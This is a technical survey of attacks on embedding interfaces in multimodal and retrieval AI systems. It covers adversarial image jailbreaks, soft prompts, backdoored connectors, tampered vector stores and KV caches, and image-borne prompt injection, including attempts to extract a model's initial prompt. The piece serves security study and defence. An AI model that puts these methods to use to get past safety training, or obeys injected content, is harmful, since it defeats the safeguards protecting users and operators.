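# Security of embedding interfaces between AI components: attacks and auditing

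## How AI components exchange vectors and where an attacker can act

An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, that an AI model uses to represent an input such as a word, a piece of an image or a document. Many AI systems consist of several models joined together, and one component often passes embeddings, not text, to the next. A vision model sends an image to a language model as embeddings, a search component uses them to rank documents, and two servers that run the same chatbot may exchange them. An embedding interface is the point where one component passes embeddings to another. Securing it is a separate problem because many safeguards for language models, from keyword filters to human reviewers, work on text, not embeddings. An attacker who can influence the embeddings may be able to change what the model does without writing any objectionable text.

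### Embeddings and the token embedding table

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model uses that number to look up the token's vector in its token embedding table, which has one row for each item in the vocabulary. Vicuna-7B, the language model in the worked example below, has a table of 32,000 rows with 4,096 numbers in each. The model learns these numbers during training, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors.

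The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of exactly 1 although the second vector is twice as long. Search systems use it to rank documents, and researchers use it to label unfamiliar vectors with words. The simplest method described in *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares a vector with every row of the token embedding table and uses the tokens for the nearest rows as its labels.

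The table look-up comes before the model's main layers, which do not depend on it. For each incoming vector h, the first layer computes (after some rescaling) a query W_Q h, a key W_K h and a value W_V h, where the W's are matrices of learned weights. The attention mechanism then compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the better the match, the more the earlier token's value contributes to the result. The matrix multiplications work on any list of 4,096 numbers, whether or not it is a row of the table, and do not check where it came from. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, says that a model is "not limited" to the embeddings of its own vocabulary. The array's shape does matter, because an array of the wrong dimensions may crash the program.

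A model can often use vectors produced by a different model. Krojer and colleagues tested three language models that had not been trained on image vectors. They connected each one to three vision encoders, making nine pairs, and trained only the small network between them, leaving the language models' weights unchanged. An AI judge gave the combined models' captions an average score of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for a finished commercial-grade vision model.

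### One image through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 is an open vision-language model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It has a simple design in which an encoder's output passes through a learned projector to a language model. The model is old by the standards of the field, but *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this design as typical.

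An encoder is a model that turns an image, a sound or a text into embeddings. The one in LLaVA-1.5 is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. For an image of height H and width W and patches of width p, the number of patches is

n = (H/p) × (W/p),

as *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) writes it, which here gives 24 × 24 = 576. A patch starts as 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels in three colours) and leaves the encoder as a vector of 1,024 numbers. On the way, the patches exchange information through attention, so a patch's vector also carries traces of the rest of the picture.

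A connector, also called a projector, converts vectors to the size that the language model takes as input. In LLaVA-1.5, it is a two-layer network that converts vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096. It has about 21 million parameters, well under 1% of the size of the language model. It outputs 576 vectors, called visual tokens, one for each image patch.

The last step inserts the visual tokens into the text sequence. The user's prompt contains a placeholder where the image belongs. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* describes a widely used implementation in which the software expands this placeholder to 576 positions and fills them with the visual tokens, while ordinary words get their vectors from the token embedding table. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in a newer model family, Qwen 2.5 VL, where the patch vectors enter the context like any other token embeddings.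 From its first layer on, the language model processes the whole sequence in the same way.

The image is now represented by 576 × 4,096 = 2,359,296 numbers, about seven times as many as the colour values in the original picture. A program that reads the prompt as text finds only a placeholder and a question.

In symbols, the system computes

y = L(C(E(x)), q).

The notation comes from *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which also uses it for sound and video, with a separate encoder for each kind of input. Here x is the image, E is the encoder, and E(x) is the encoder's output, a grid of 576 by 1,024 numbers. C is the connector, and C(E(x)) is the grid of 576 by 4,096 numbers that crosses the interface. L is the language model, q is the text prompt, and y is the output text.

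Current systems change the number of patches and tokens more than the overall design. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring ones to produce 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *GroundAnything* (2026), which uses the vision encoder of the Chinese model Kimi K3, also handles up to 4,096 patches but keeps 1,024 visual tokens, one for each two-by-two block of patches.

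Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a change that does affect security, because image vectors enter its language model in more than one place. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this technique, known as DeepStack: features from three levels of the vision encoder pass through their own connectors, and the model then adds them to the internal vectors of its first three layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entrances affect the model's answers. They recoloured one object in a photograph, fed the altered version to some entrances and the original to the others, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, altering only the later entrances changed 63% of the answers, while altering only the main entrance, at the input, changed 5%. In two Qwen3-VL models, the main entrance changed 65 to 74% of the answers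 and the later ones changed none. An inspector who examined only the vectors at the input would therefore cover most of what decides a colour question in Qwen3-VL, but very little of it in the original DeepStack model.

### Three kinds of connector

LLaVA's connector is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers that converts each patch vector separately and keeps all of them. The original LLaVA used a single layer. Liu and colleagues report that pretraining such a connector took only about six hours on eight A100 graphics processors, with 558,000 image-text pairs.

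A query-based connector compresses the image patches using a fixed number of learned query vectors. Each query gathers information from all the patches by attention, and only the results go to the language model. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) traces the idea through BLIP-2, which compresses any image into 32 vectors, and Qwen-VL, which uses 256. It also notes that many later models adopted the MLP design, although experimental results conflict on how much the choice affects quality.

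In a cross-attention connector, the image vectors are not added to the text sequence. DeepMind's Flamingo inserts new attention layers into the language model, and the text tokens draw on a set of 64 image vectors through these layers. This matters to an attacker because cross-attention layers are part of the language model, while an MLP or a query-based connector can be a separate file that one person trains and another downloads. Wang and colleagues therefore leave cross-attention layers out of their study of malicious connectors.

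Some models have no such connector. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) distinguishes "native" multimodal models, which learn to handle images and language together from end to end and may have no separately trained encoder. An outsider can't supply a connector for these models, but could still attack them with an altered image because they also turn pixels into vectors.

### Other interfaces

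Retrieval-augmented generation pairs a language model, the generator, with a retriever that searches a collection of documents. In ordinary systems, an embedding model converts every passage and the user's question into vectors, the retriever selects the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's, and the generator receives only their text. Some newer designs give the generator vectors in place of some or all of the text. *xRAG* (2024) treats a document's search vector like an image feature and sends it through a two-layer connector into the generator, where one vector replaces about 175 tokens. On six tasks with the model Mistral-7B, the average score was 42.5, against 43.6 with the full text and 36.5 with no document. *REFRAG* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compresses each chunk of, for example, 16 or 32 tokens into one vector and places these vectors beside the embedded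 question, which produced the first word of the answer up to 31 times sooner. A learned rule selects a few chunks to pass on in full. A filter on retrieved text cannot read the compressed chunks. If the system also keeps the original passages, the filter can check those, but the check is useful only while each passage still matches its vector.

A soft prompt is a sequence of input vectors found by optimization. Its maker freezes the language model, picks the outputs that the prompt should produce, and adjusts the vectors until those outputs become likely. The vectors occupy the same positions as an ordinary prompt but need not correspond to any words, because the procedure doesn't restrict them to rows of the token embedding table. Twenty such vectors for Vicuna-7B make a file of 81,920 numbers. Soft prompts can be downloaded or sent in a request. With one setting switched on, vLLM's server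 accepts encoded vectors anywhere in a chat message, and its documentation advises operators to enable this for trusted users only.

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a small file of weight changes that gives a base model a new skill or style. Where the model has a weight matrix W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 (their shorter dimension), the adapter stores 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. An adapter changes the function that computes the vectors rather than sending a vector across an interface, so it can potentially alter every vector after the first layer it modifies, for every prompt, without changing the prompt itself.

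The key-value (KV) cache stores the keys and values that attention computes for each token. These do not change as the answer grows, so later tokens can reuse them. The language model in *GroundAnything* has 36 layers with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so every token adds 36 × 2 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers to the cache, compared with 2,560 in its input vector. Operators send caches between machines to avoid processing the same text twice, and some newer systems convert one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. The receiving model then continues from the earlier text without receiving the text itself.

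### The terms for attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change δ to an input that alters what a model does with it. The attacker submits x + δ instead of x and, in the notation above, looks for a δ such that

L(C(E(x + δ)), q) = y_target, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bound ε is the perturbation budget. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that δ can be measured in different ways. The common L∞ norm takes the largest change to any single value, so on a colour scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets every value in the picture change by at most 8, which a viewer will often miss. The L0 norm counts the changed values and lets each of them change freely, which suits a conspicuous sticker in one corner. An attack is targeted if it has a chosen y_target and untargeted if any wrong output will do, which is usually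 easier to achieve.

To find δ, an attacker needs information about the system. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute and follow gradients, which show how the probability of the desired output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines white-box access more broadly to include knowledge of the training data, and calls everything in between gray-box. The distinction is not always sharp in practice. An attacker without access to the target can compute the perturbation on an openly available model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. A closed product may also contain a public encoder, which gives the attacker white-box access to the part that matters most for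 the attack.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or component that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output the attacker's label. Unlike a perturbation, which exploits an unmodified model, a backdoor requires someone to change the model first, through its training data or its weights. This gives the attacker a component that behaves normally in tests. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users would set it off themselves.

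Studies report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal. For example, 300 successes in 400 attempts are an ASR of 75%. An ASR means little without the goal. If one team counts any wrong caption as a success and another counts only the exact sentence it chose, 90% by the first standard can be a weaker result than 50% by the second. Studies should also report the budget and the attacker's access alongside the ASR.

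### Where an attacker can act

Most research concerns the raw input. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video. Thirty-six assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, and the other 9 mix these. The attacker can be someone other than the user, because a picture on a web page or in an e-mail is enough if the system later processes it for the user.

An attacker can also act through the supply of components. Developers often assemble a system from public parts. Wang and colleagues point out that in projects such as PandaGPT, the encoder and language model come from their official sources, while the connector is a separate download. Whoever builds the connector has white-box access to both models, because they are public and the connector has to fit them.

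Stored vectors are a third point where an attacker can act. The system in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (2026) compresses each document once, in advance, and stores the vectors so that they are immediately available when a question arrives. Anyone who can write to such a store between compression and use can change what the generator receives without changing the document.

The security of vectors in transit depends on the network. In split inference, one machine runs the encoder and sends image features to another that runs the language model. vLLM's *Security* page describes traffic between the machines of an installation, including KV caches, as "insecure by default" because the underlying PyTorch library sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. Operators therefore have to isolate the network themselves. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* records a flaw in vLLM's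 cache transfer that gave unauthorized access to KV caches over the network. Red Hat rated it moderate because it arises only in particular deployments, and NIST's *CVE-2025-47277 Detail* limits it to versions 0.6.5 through 0.8.4 with one transfer method. If a server accepts vectors in requests, its customers are in much the same position as an attacker on the network, since they can send vectors without breaking in.

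The table lists the four positions. Its last column covers only inputs. The answer comes out as text in every case, so an output filter may catch what an input filter could not.

| Position | What the attacker changes | Access needed | What reaches a text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The image, sound or document x, before the encoder | Ability to submit the input or to publish it where the system will pick it up; a copy of the encoder or a surrogate to compute the change | The prompt and a placeholder for an image or sound; the full text of a document |
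| Third-party component | The encoder E, the connector C, an adapter or a soft prompt | Ability to publish a file that a developer installs; usually local copies of the public parts it must fit | Ordinary prompts; nothing from the component itself |
| Stored vector | An entry in a document index or a saved KV cache | Write access to the store | The original text, if the system kept it, which may no longer match the vector |
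| Vector in transit | Visual tokens, prompt vectors or a KV cache on the way to the language model | A place on the network between the machines, or an account on a server that accepts vectors | Any text sent alongside; nothing of the vectors |

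## How vectors differ from text as an input: capacity, unused points and transfer between models

The inability of text filters to read vectors matters more because a vector can do more than a word can. A single input vector can make a model write out more than a thousand words, and almost all possible vectors correspond to no word. However, a vector prepared for one model often has no effect on another, which makes vectors harder for attackers to use.

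### Capacity

An input vector holds far more data than it takes to name a token. Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, and at 16 bits per number each one contains 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes only log₂(128,256), or about 17 bits. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, derive an upper bound on the number of tokens L that one vector could specify:

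L ≤ (d × b) / log₂|V|

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, b is the number of bits per entry, and |V| is the vocabulary size. For Llama-3.2-1B, the bound is about 1,931 tokens.

They then tested how much of this space a model can use. They froze the language model's weights and optimized a soft prompt of one vector for up to 5,000 steps to make each next token of a text more probable. Each text needed its own vector, which took between a dozen seconds and 20 minutes to compute. The table compares the theoretical bound with the longest texts that the models predicted with 99% accuracy.

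| Model | Numbers per vector | Theoretical bound (tokens) | Text from books (tokens) | Random words (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 787 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 1,931 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 3,862 | 1,568 | 792 |

The book passages are longer because a model can predict many of their words without the vector. The difference is much smaller in bits. One vector removed about 4,900 bits of Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty about a book passage and about 4,500 bits for random words. The limit therefore depends on how unpredictable a text is to the model, not on its length or subject. It also depends on the model used. Llama-3.2-1B recovered three times as much text from one vector as Pythia-1.4B did, although their vectors are the same size.

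Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens. The vectors take up fewer positions in the model's input than the tokens would, but they don't compress the text in the usual sense, since a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up more disk space than the 1,568 tokens do as plain text.

The 99% figure is misleading because the model always received the correct preceding tokens, even after a mistake, whereas in use it continues from its own output. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,568 tokens. Accuracy was 99.96% by the original measure but averaged only 40% when the model had to continue from its own output. The spread around that average was so wide that most texts must have been reproduced either almost completely or hardly at all. In further tests,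 the errors clustered in the first two tokens, and a wrong beginning throws off the rest of the text. The researchers then added one token at a time, continuing only once the model reproduced the whole text so far. This gave perfect reproduction of 1,438 tokens on average, and of 1,697 in a variant that confined the search to fewer dimensions. The original claim about capacity therefore roughly holds, but its accuracy threshold was too lenient.

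Other work supports this. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes single vectors that make an unchanged model reproduce a text word for word. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) reports generating multi-token texts in a single pass through a frozen model.

Neither Kuratov's team nor Tarasov's tested harmful text. Since random words fit about as well as literature, a harmful passage would presumably fit too, and Kuratov and colleagues mention "altering the behavior of aligned models" among the possible misuses. But an attacker must already have a passage to make a model recite it. The experiments show that a few vectors can carry a long text past an input filter, but not that a model would follow instructions hidden in this way, and some evidence suggests it would not. Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector in front of multiple-choice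 questions while leaving the original text in place. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell to almost zero, although a random vector in the same position did little harm. The optimized vector forces one particular output and disrupts the model's other abilities. When the team blocked the model's first few layers from attending to the vector, its accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but it could no longer reproduce the text. An attacker who wants a model to work normally while obeying a hidden instruction would have to optimize for that behaviour instead.

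### Unused points

Each token in a model's vocabulary is a point in a continuous space. Vicuna-7B has 32,000 tokens (about 2¹⁵), while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. A text prompt can use only the points that belong to tokens. Safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, uses text and, for some models, images, so it covers almost none of the remaining space.

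Models still respond to these unused points in an orderly way. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) fed models vectors that lay between the embeddings of two words. The models treated these vectors as meaningful and distinct from either word. In another experiment, the team left the vectors unchanged but reduced the weight that attention gave to each of four repetitions of "apple". As the weight fell, Llama 3's count of the fruits mentioned in the sentence dropped from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. The model had no special training for these partial weights, which written text cannot express.

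Many different vectors can also have the same effect. Kuratov and colleagues computed several vectors for the same 64-token text from different random starting points. Almost no two had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. A blocklist of known harmful vectors would therefore miss most other vectors with the same effects.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove something stronger: for a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, some sequence of input vectors produces any chosen sequence of output vectors. Each half of a transformer layer adds the result of a computation f to its own input,

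g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where LN rescales the vector to a limited size. Because f only ever receives vectors of limited size, its results are limited too. To obtain a chosen output y, one needs an x for which x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side maps any sufficiently large ball around the origin into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one point where it was. That point is the required x. The same argument works for each layer in turn, and so for the whole model.

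The theorem still holds after safety training changes the weights inside f, so safety training cannot remove such inputs. In a demonstration, GPT-2, a model from 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article when given input vectors found for this purpose. The theorem assumes control over every input vector in a single pass, so it does not cover text prompts or a model that generates one token after another. It also proves only that the inputs exist, and finding them could take an impractical amount of computation.

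A system can close off the unused points by rounding every vector to an entry in a fixed table. Meta's Chameleon models do this with images, turning each into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested how well this protects against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Rounding blocks the gradients that an attacker needs, so they replaced it with a small network while they computed their images. One version of this network passed arbitrary vectors to the language model. Its images succeeded on 70% of harmful requests with the network in place, but on none once rounding was restored. An attacker who plans for the rounding can do better. A second version passed weighted mixtures of real tokens, and its success rate fell only from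 71% to 48% when rounding was restored.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

An attack transfers if it also works on models other than the one it was computed for. Anyone who relies on a surrogate needs attacks that transfer. Text jailbreaks can do so. In 2023, a method called GCG used open models to find token strings that also worked on several commercial chatbots. Altered images had long transferred between image classifiers, so researchers expected image jailbreaks to transfer too.

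Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open vision-language models. Each image they optimized jailbroke the model it targeted, usually within 500 steps, and worked for many different harmful requests. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. They then optimized single images against eight models at once. This took no more steps than attacking one model, and the resulting images worked on all eight but still did not transfer to others.

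The attack transferred only to models closely related to the one attacked. Among models that started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data, a judge's score for harmful and helpful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Another pair also started from identical weights, but one model had an extra training stage for its connector alone, and the attack did not transfer between them. This suggests that the connector is important for transfer. When the team attacked eight models very similar to the target, transfer was almost complete, except to the model with the extra connector training.

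Rando and colleagues found the same with Chameleon. After rounding, their images still succeeded 48% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model, but they never succeeded on the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6 they succeeded 10% of the time, against 8.8% with no attack. Text strings from GCG raised LLaVA-1.6's rate by up to 32.5 points, although another set of strings, computed with more training requests, did no better than no attack.

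### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, set out to explain these failures. They distinguish attacks in data space, which change the input that all models share, from attacks in representation space, which change the vectors inside one model. Their proof uses a network with a simple form:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The function φ turns the input x into a representation, a vector of H numbers, and the readout w is another vector that turns the representation into a single output. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. It computes

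(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any data-space attack has exactly the same effect on both.

Now suppose that an attacker adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output becomes

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · (Qδ),

so it changes by w · (Qδ). For the effect to be the same whatever δ the attacker chooses, Qᵀw must equal w, which means that Q must preserve the readout direction. A two-dimensional case shows what happens otherwise. Let w = (1, 0) and δ = (0.1, 0), which raises the first network's output by 0.1. If Q is a quarter turn, then Qδ = (0, 0.1) and the second network's output does not change. If Q is a half turn, the output falls by 0.1, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

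To see how much of an attack survives on average, the authors let Q be a random rotation or reflection. With a limit ε on the length of δ, the attacker's best choice against the first network points along the readout: δ = εw/‖w‖. The transfer ratio R is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Q is random, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean of R is 0. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of R² is 1/H, which is also the variance. For large H, R is close to normally distributed, and its average size is

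E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH)).

For H = 4,096, the size of the vectors in Vicuna-7B, this is about 0.012. The attack keeps little more than 1% of its strength, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. The paper's bound on the probability of a ratio of size t or more is 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), so the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion.

The result depends on the attacker not knowing Q. An attacker who knew Q could send Q⁻¹δ and get the full effect, and researchers have had some success translating between different models' embedding spaces without matched examples. The paper also acknowledges that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

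### Experiments and the exception for aligned models

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on those attacked. Changes to the internal vectors worked as well as pixel changes on the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on the others. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there.

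One study tested whether soft prompts of 80 vectors transfer between language models. It divided eight models into three groups by vector size, which a soft prompt has to match, and optimized each prompt to make one model answer harmful requests. The prompts mostly had no effect on the other models in the group. Unstable optimization weakens this evidence, since success varied widely from run to run even on the attacked model.

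The researchers optimized strings of text tokens against two vision-language models at a time, then tried them on 14 others from the collection that had resisted image jailbreaks. The strings' success rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the model, whereas image jailbreaks had transferred to almost none.

Representation-space attacks did transfer between models whose internal vectors were already aligned. The 13 versions tested were saved while fine-tuning one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets. At the layer compared, any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, against less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions, often with no loss of strength. Many developers build on the same few public models, so an attacker who prepares a soft prompt on the public original can expect a good chance of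 success against a lightly fine-tuned version.

The team found a similar exception for images. When they optimized the connector's output vectors instead of the image, the attack transferred to other vision-language models. They conclude that image jailbreaks don't transfer because different models' connectors represent the same image very differently. If so, an attacker who can insert vectors after the connector avoids this obstacle.

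However, applying the theory to images takes an extra step. Pixels count as data under the proof's definition, and they behaved as data in the classifier experiment. Gupta and colleagues argue that in a vision-language model only text is really data, while an image acts more like a disturbance of the model's internal vectors. This is plausible for a language model with a vision encoder attached later, but the proof does not establish it, because two models with different connectors compute different functions of the pixels.

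A simpler explanation, suggested by Schaeffer and colleagues, is that an image offers too much freedom. There are around 10^2,000,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels, compared with at most about 10^100 possible 20-token strings, so the optimizer can easily find an image that exploits the peculiarities of the attacked models. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks were impossible, and later work has produced some. Cui, Li and colleagues also blame overfitting to the attacked model in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). They report images that do transfer after they restricted the search and rewarded the general meaning of an answer instead of its exact words. Other researchers have made altered images work on commercial models, so the failures of 2024 were at least partly due to the methods used.

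## Images altered to control what a vision encoder sends

Schaeffer and colleagues computed their image jailbreaks by working back from the words of the desired answer, through the whole vision-language model, to the pixels. In a simpler attack that doesn't use a desired answer, the attacker changes a picture slightly until the vision encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a different picture. The rest of the system then responds as if it had been shown the other picture. In tests from August 2026, an attack of this kind made five recent commercial models misdescribe images in about two-thirds of attempts.

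### Matching a target's embedding

The attacker chooses a source image x, which people will see, and a target image t, whose content the model should report. With E for the encoder and δ for the change to the pixels, the aim is to

minimize D(E(x + δ), E(t)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

D is a distance between embeddings, often 1 minus their cosine similarity. The attacker uses the gradient of D to adjust the pixels step by step within the budget ε.

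The language model does not appear in the formula. In a system like LLaVA, the connector C and the language model L receive nothing of the picture except the encoder's output. If the match were perfect, then

L(C(E(x + δ)), q) = L(C(E(t)), q)

would hold for every connector, every language model and every question q. The attacker therefore needs gradients only from the encoder, which is often a public model that the developer adopted unchanged. The same altered image works with many questions, and it may work on products that did not exist when the attacker made it.

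Real matches are only approximate. A typical encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch. An image can match the target's summary vector but still have quite different patch vectors, which LLaVA passes on.

The equation also implies that an altered image can do roughly what the target picture would do if the attacker submitted it openly, but not much more. The attacker gains concealment, because a person sees only the harmless source and may even submit the altered image unknowingly.

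### A harmful request split between text and image

An attack called AttackVLM used this objective in 2023 to produce wrong captions. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) used it to obtain prohibited answers by splitting a harmful request between text and image. The text asked something vague, such as how to make the objects in the picture, and the altered image supplied the prohibited subject. The text contained nothing harmful to refuse, and the models' refusal training, which used only text, had not covered subjects that arrived as visual tokens.

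The team tried four kinds of target: the subject's name, embedded by CLIP's text encoder; a picture of the written words; a picture of the subject; and a picture containing both. They sent 6,400 queries in eight categories of prohibited content to two open models, and three volunteers judged the answers without seeing the inputs. Attacks using the three picture targets succeeded in 85 to 87% of attempts on LLaVA and 60 to 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The researchers attribute the second model's lower rate to its weaker understanding of images, not to better safety.

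Attacks using targets from the text encoder succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, with a separation called the modality gap. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that an image altered to move towards a text's position ends up far from where real images lie, so the language model can extract little meaning from it.

The split got past the refusals, and an openly harmful picture would presumably have done so too. The alteration hid that picture from people and filters. The attack's success on a newer model therefore depends on whether that model's safety training covers images. The alteration took only 10 to 15 minutes on one modest graphics processor.

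The same method can also carry indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material a model processes for someone else. The researchers included altered images with ordinary requests, such as for a cover letter or an e-mail asking for a day off. On average, the attacker's hidden content appeared in 75 to 81% of LLaVA's replies and 36 to 42% of LLaMA-Adapter V2's. Written commands hidden this way, such as one to reveal the model's initial prompt, worked only occasionally.

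### Adversarial illusions

Some encoders place several kinds of input in one embedding space, so that the embedding of a dog photograph lies close to that of a recording of barking. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked two of these encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*. An adversarial illusion is an image or sound altered so that its embedding lies close to that of a chosen input of another kind. For example, an attacker can alter a photograph so that its embedding is close to that of a chosen sentence. The attacker doesn't need a picture that expresses the sentence, and the application doesn't need to accept text.

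In ImageBind, a photograph and its correct label had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29. A perturbation budget of 1 raised a photograph's similarity to a randomly chosen label to 0.57, and a budget of 16 raised it to 0.96. A classifier that picks the nearest label chose the attacker's label for 93% of the images at a budget of 1 and for all of them at 16. Altered sounds also reached a 100% success rate on ImageBind with a large enough budget. With thermal images, a budget of 8 made the classifier label every person as a street and every street as a person.

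The illusions also affected components that generate content from the embeddings. When an image generator worked from the altered embeddings, a separate classifier assigned 64% of its pictures to the attacker's label and none to the original one. That match rate was higher than for unaltered photographs, where 42% of the generated pictures matched the correct label.

These text targets worked, although those in *Jailbreak in Pieces* had failed. The difference may come from the component that uses the encoder's output. A classifier picks the nearest label even if the image's embedding is unlike any real photograph's. The generators receive the shared-space vector that the attack matched, whereas LLaVA receives patch vectors.

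### Attacks on commercial models in 2026

The makers of commercial models do not publish their encoders, so an attacker has to use surrogates. Attackers usually optimize one image against several public encoders at once, hoping that a change that moves all of their embeddings towards the target will do the same in an unknown encoder. M-Attack (2025) compared random crops of the altered image with the target, and FOA-Attack (2025) also compared patches. M-Attack-v2 averaged over more crops to make the optimization more stable, and MPCAttack combined encoders trained in different ways.

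*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) improves on these attacks with FRA-Attack. It compares the rapid variation from patch to patch, which carries much of an image's detail, and filters out the part of the gradient most likely to reflect one surrogate's peculiarities. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents another improvement, PRAF-Attack, which also compares vectors from the encoders' intermediate layers and moves from a coarse version of the target to a sharp one.

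The strongest results come from IAU-FOA, an extension of FOA-Attack. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use five surrogates: three versions of CLIP, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. For each surrogate, the attack reduces the sum of a global and a local distance:

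(1 − cos(g, g′)) + λ Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

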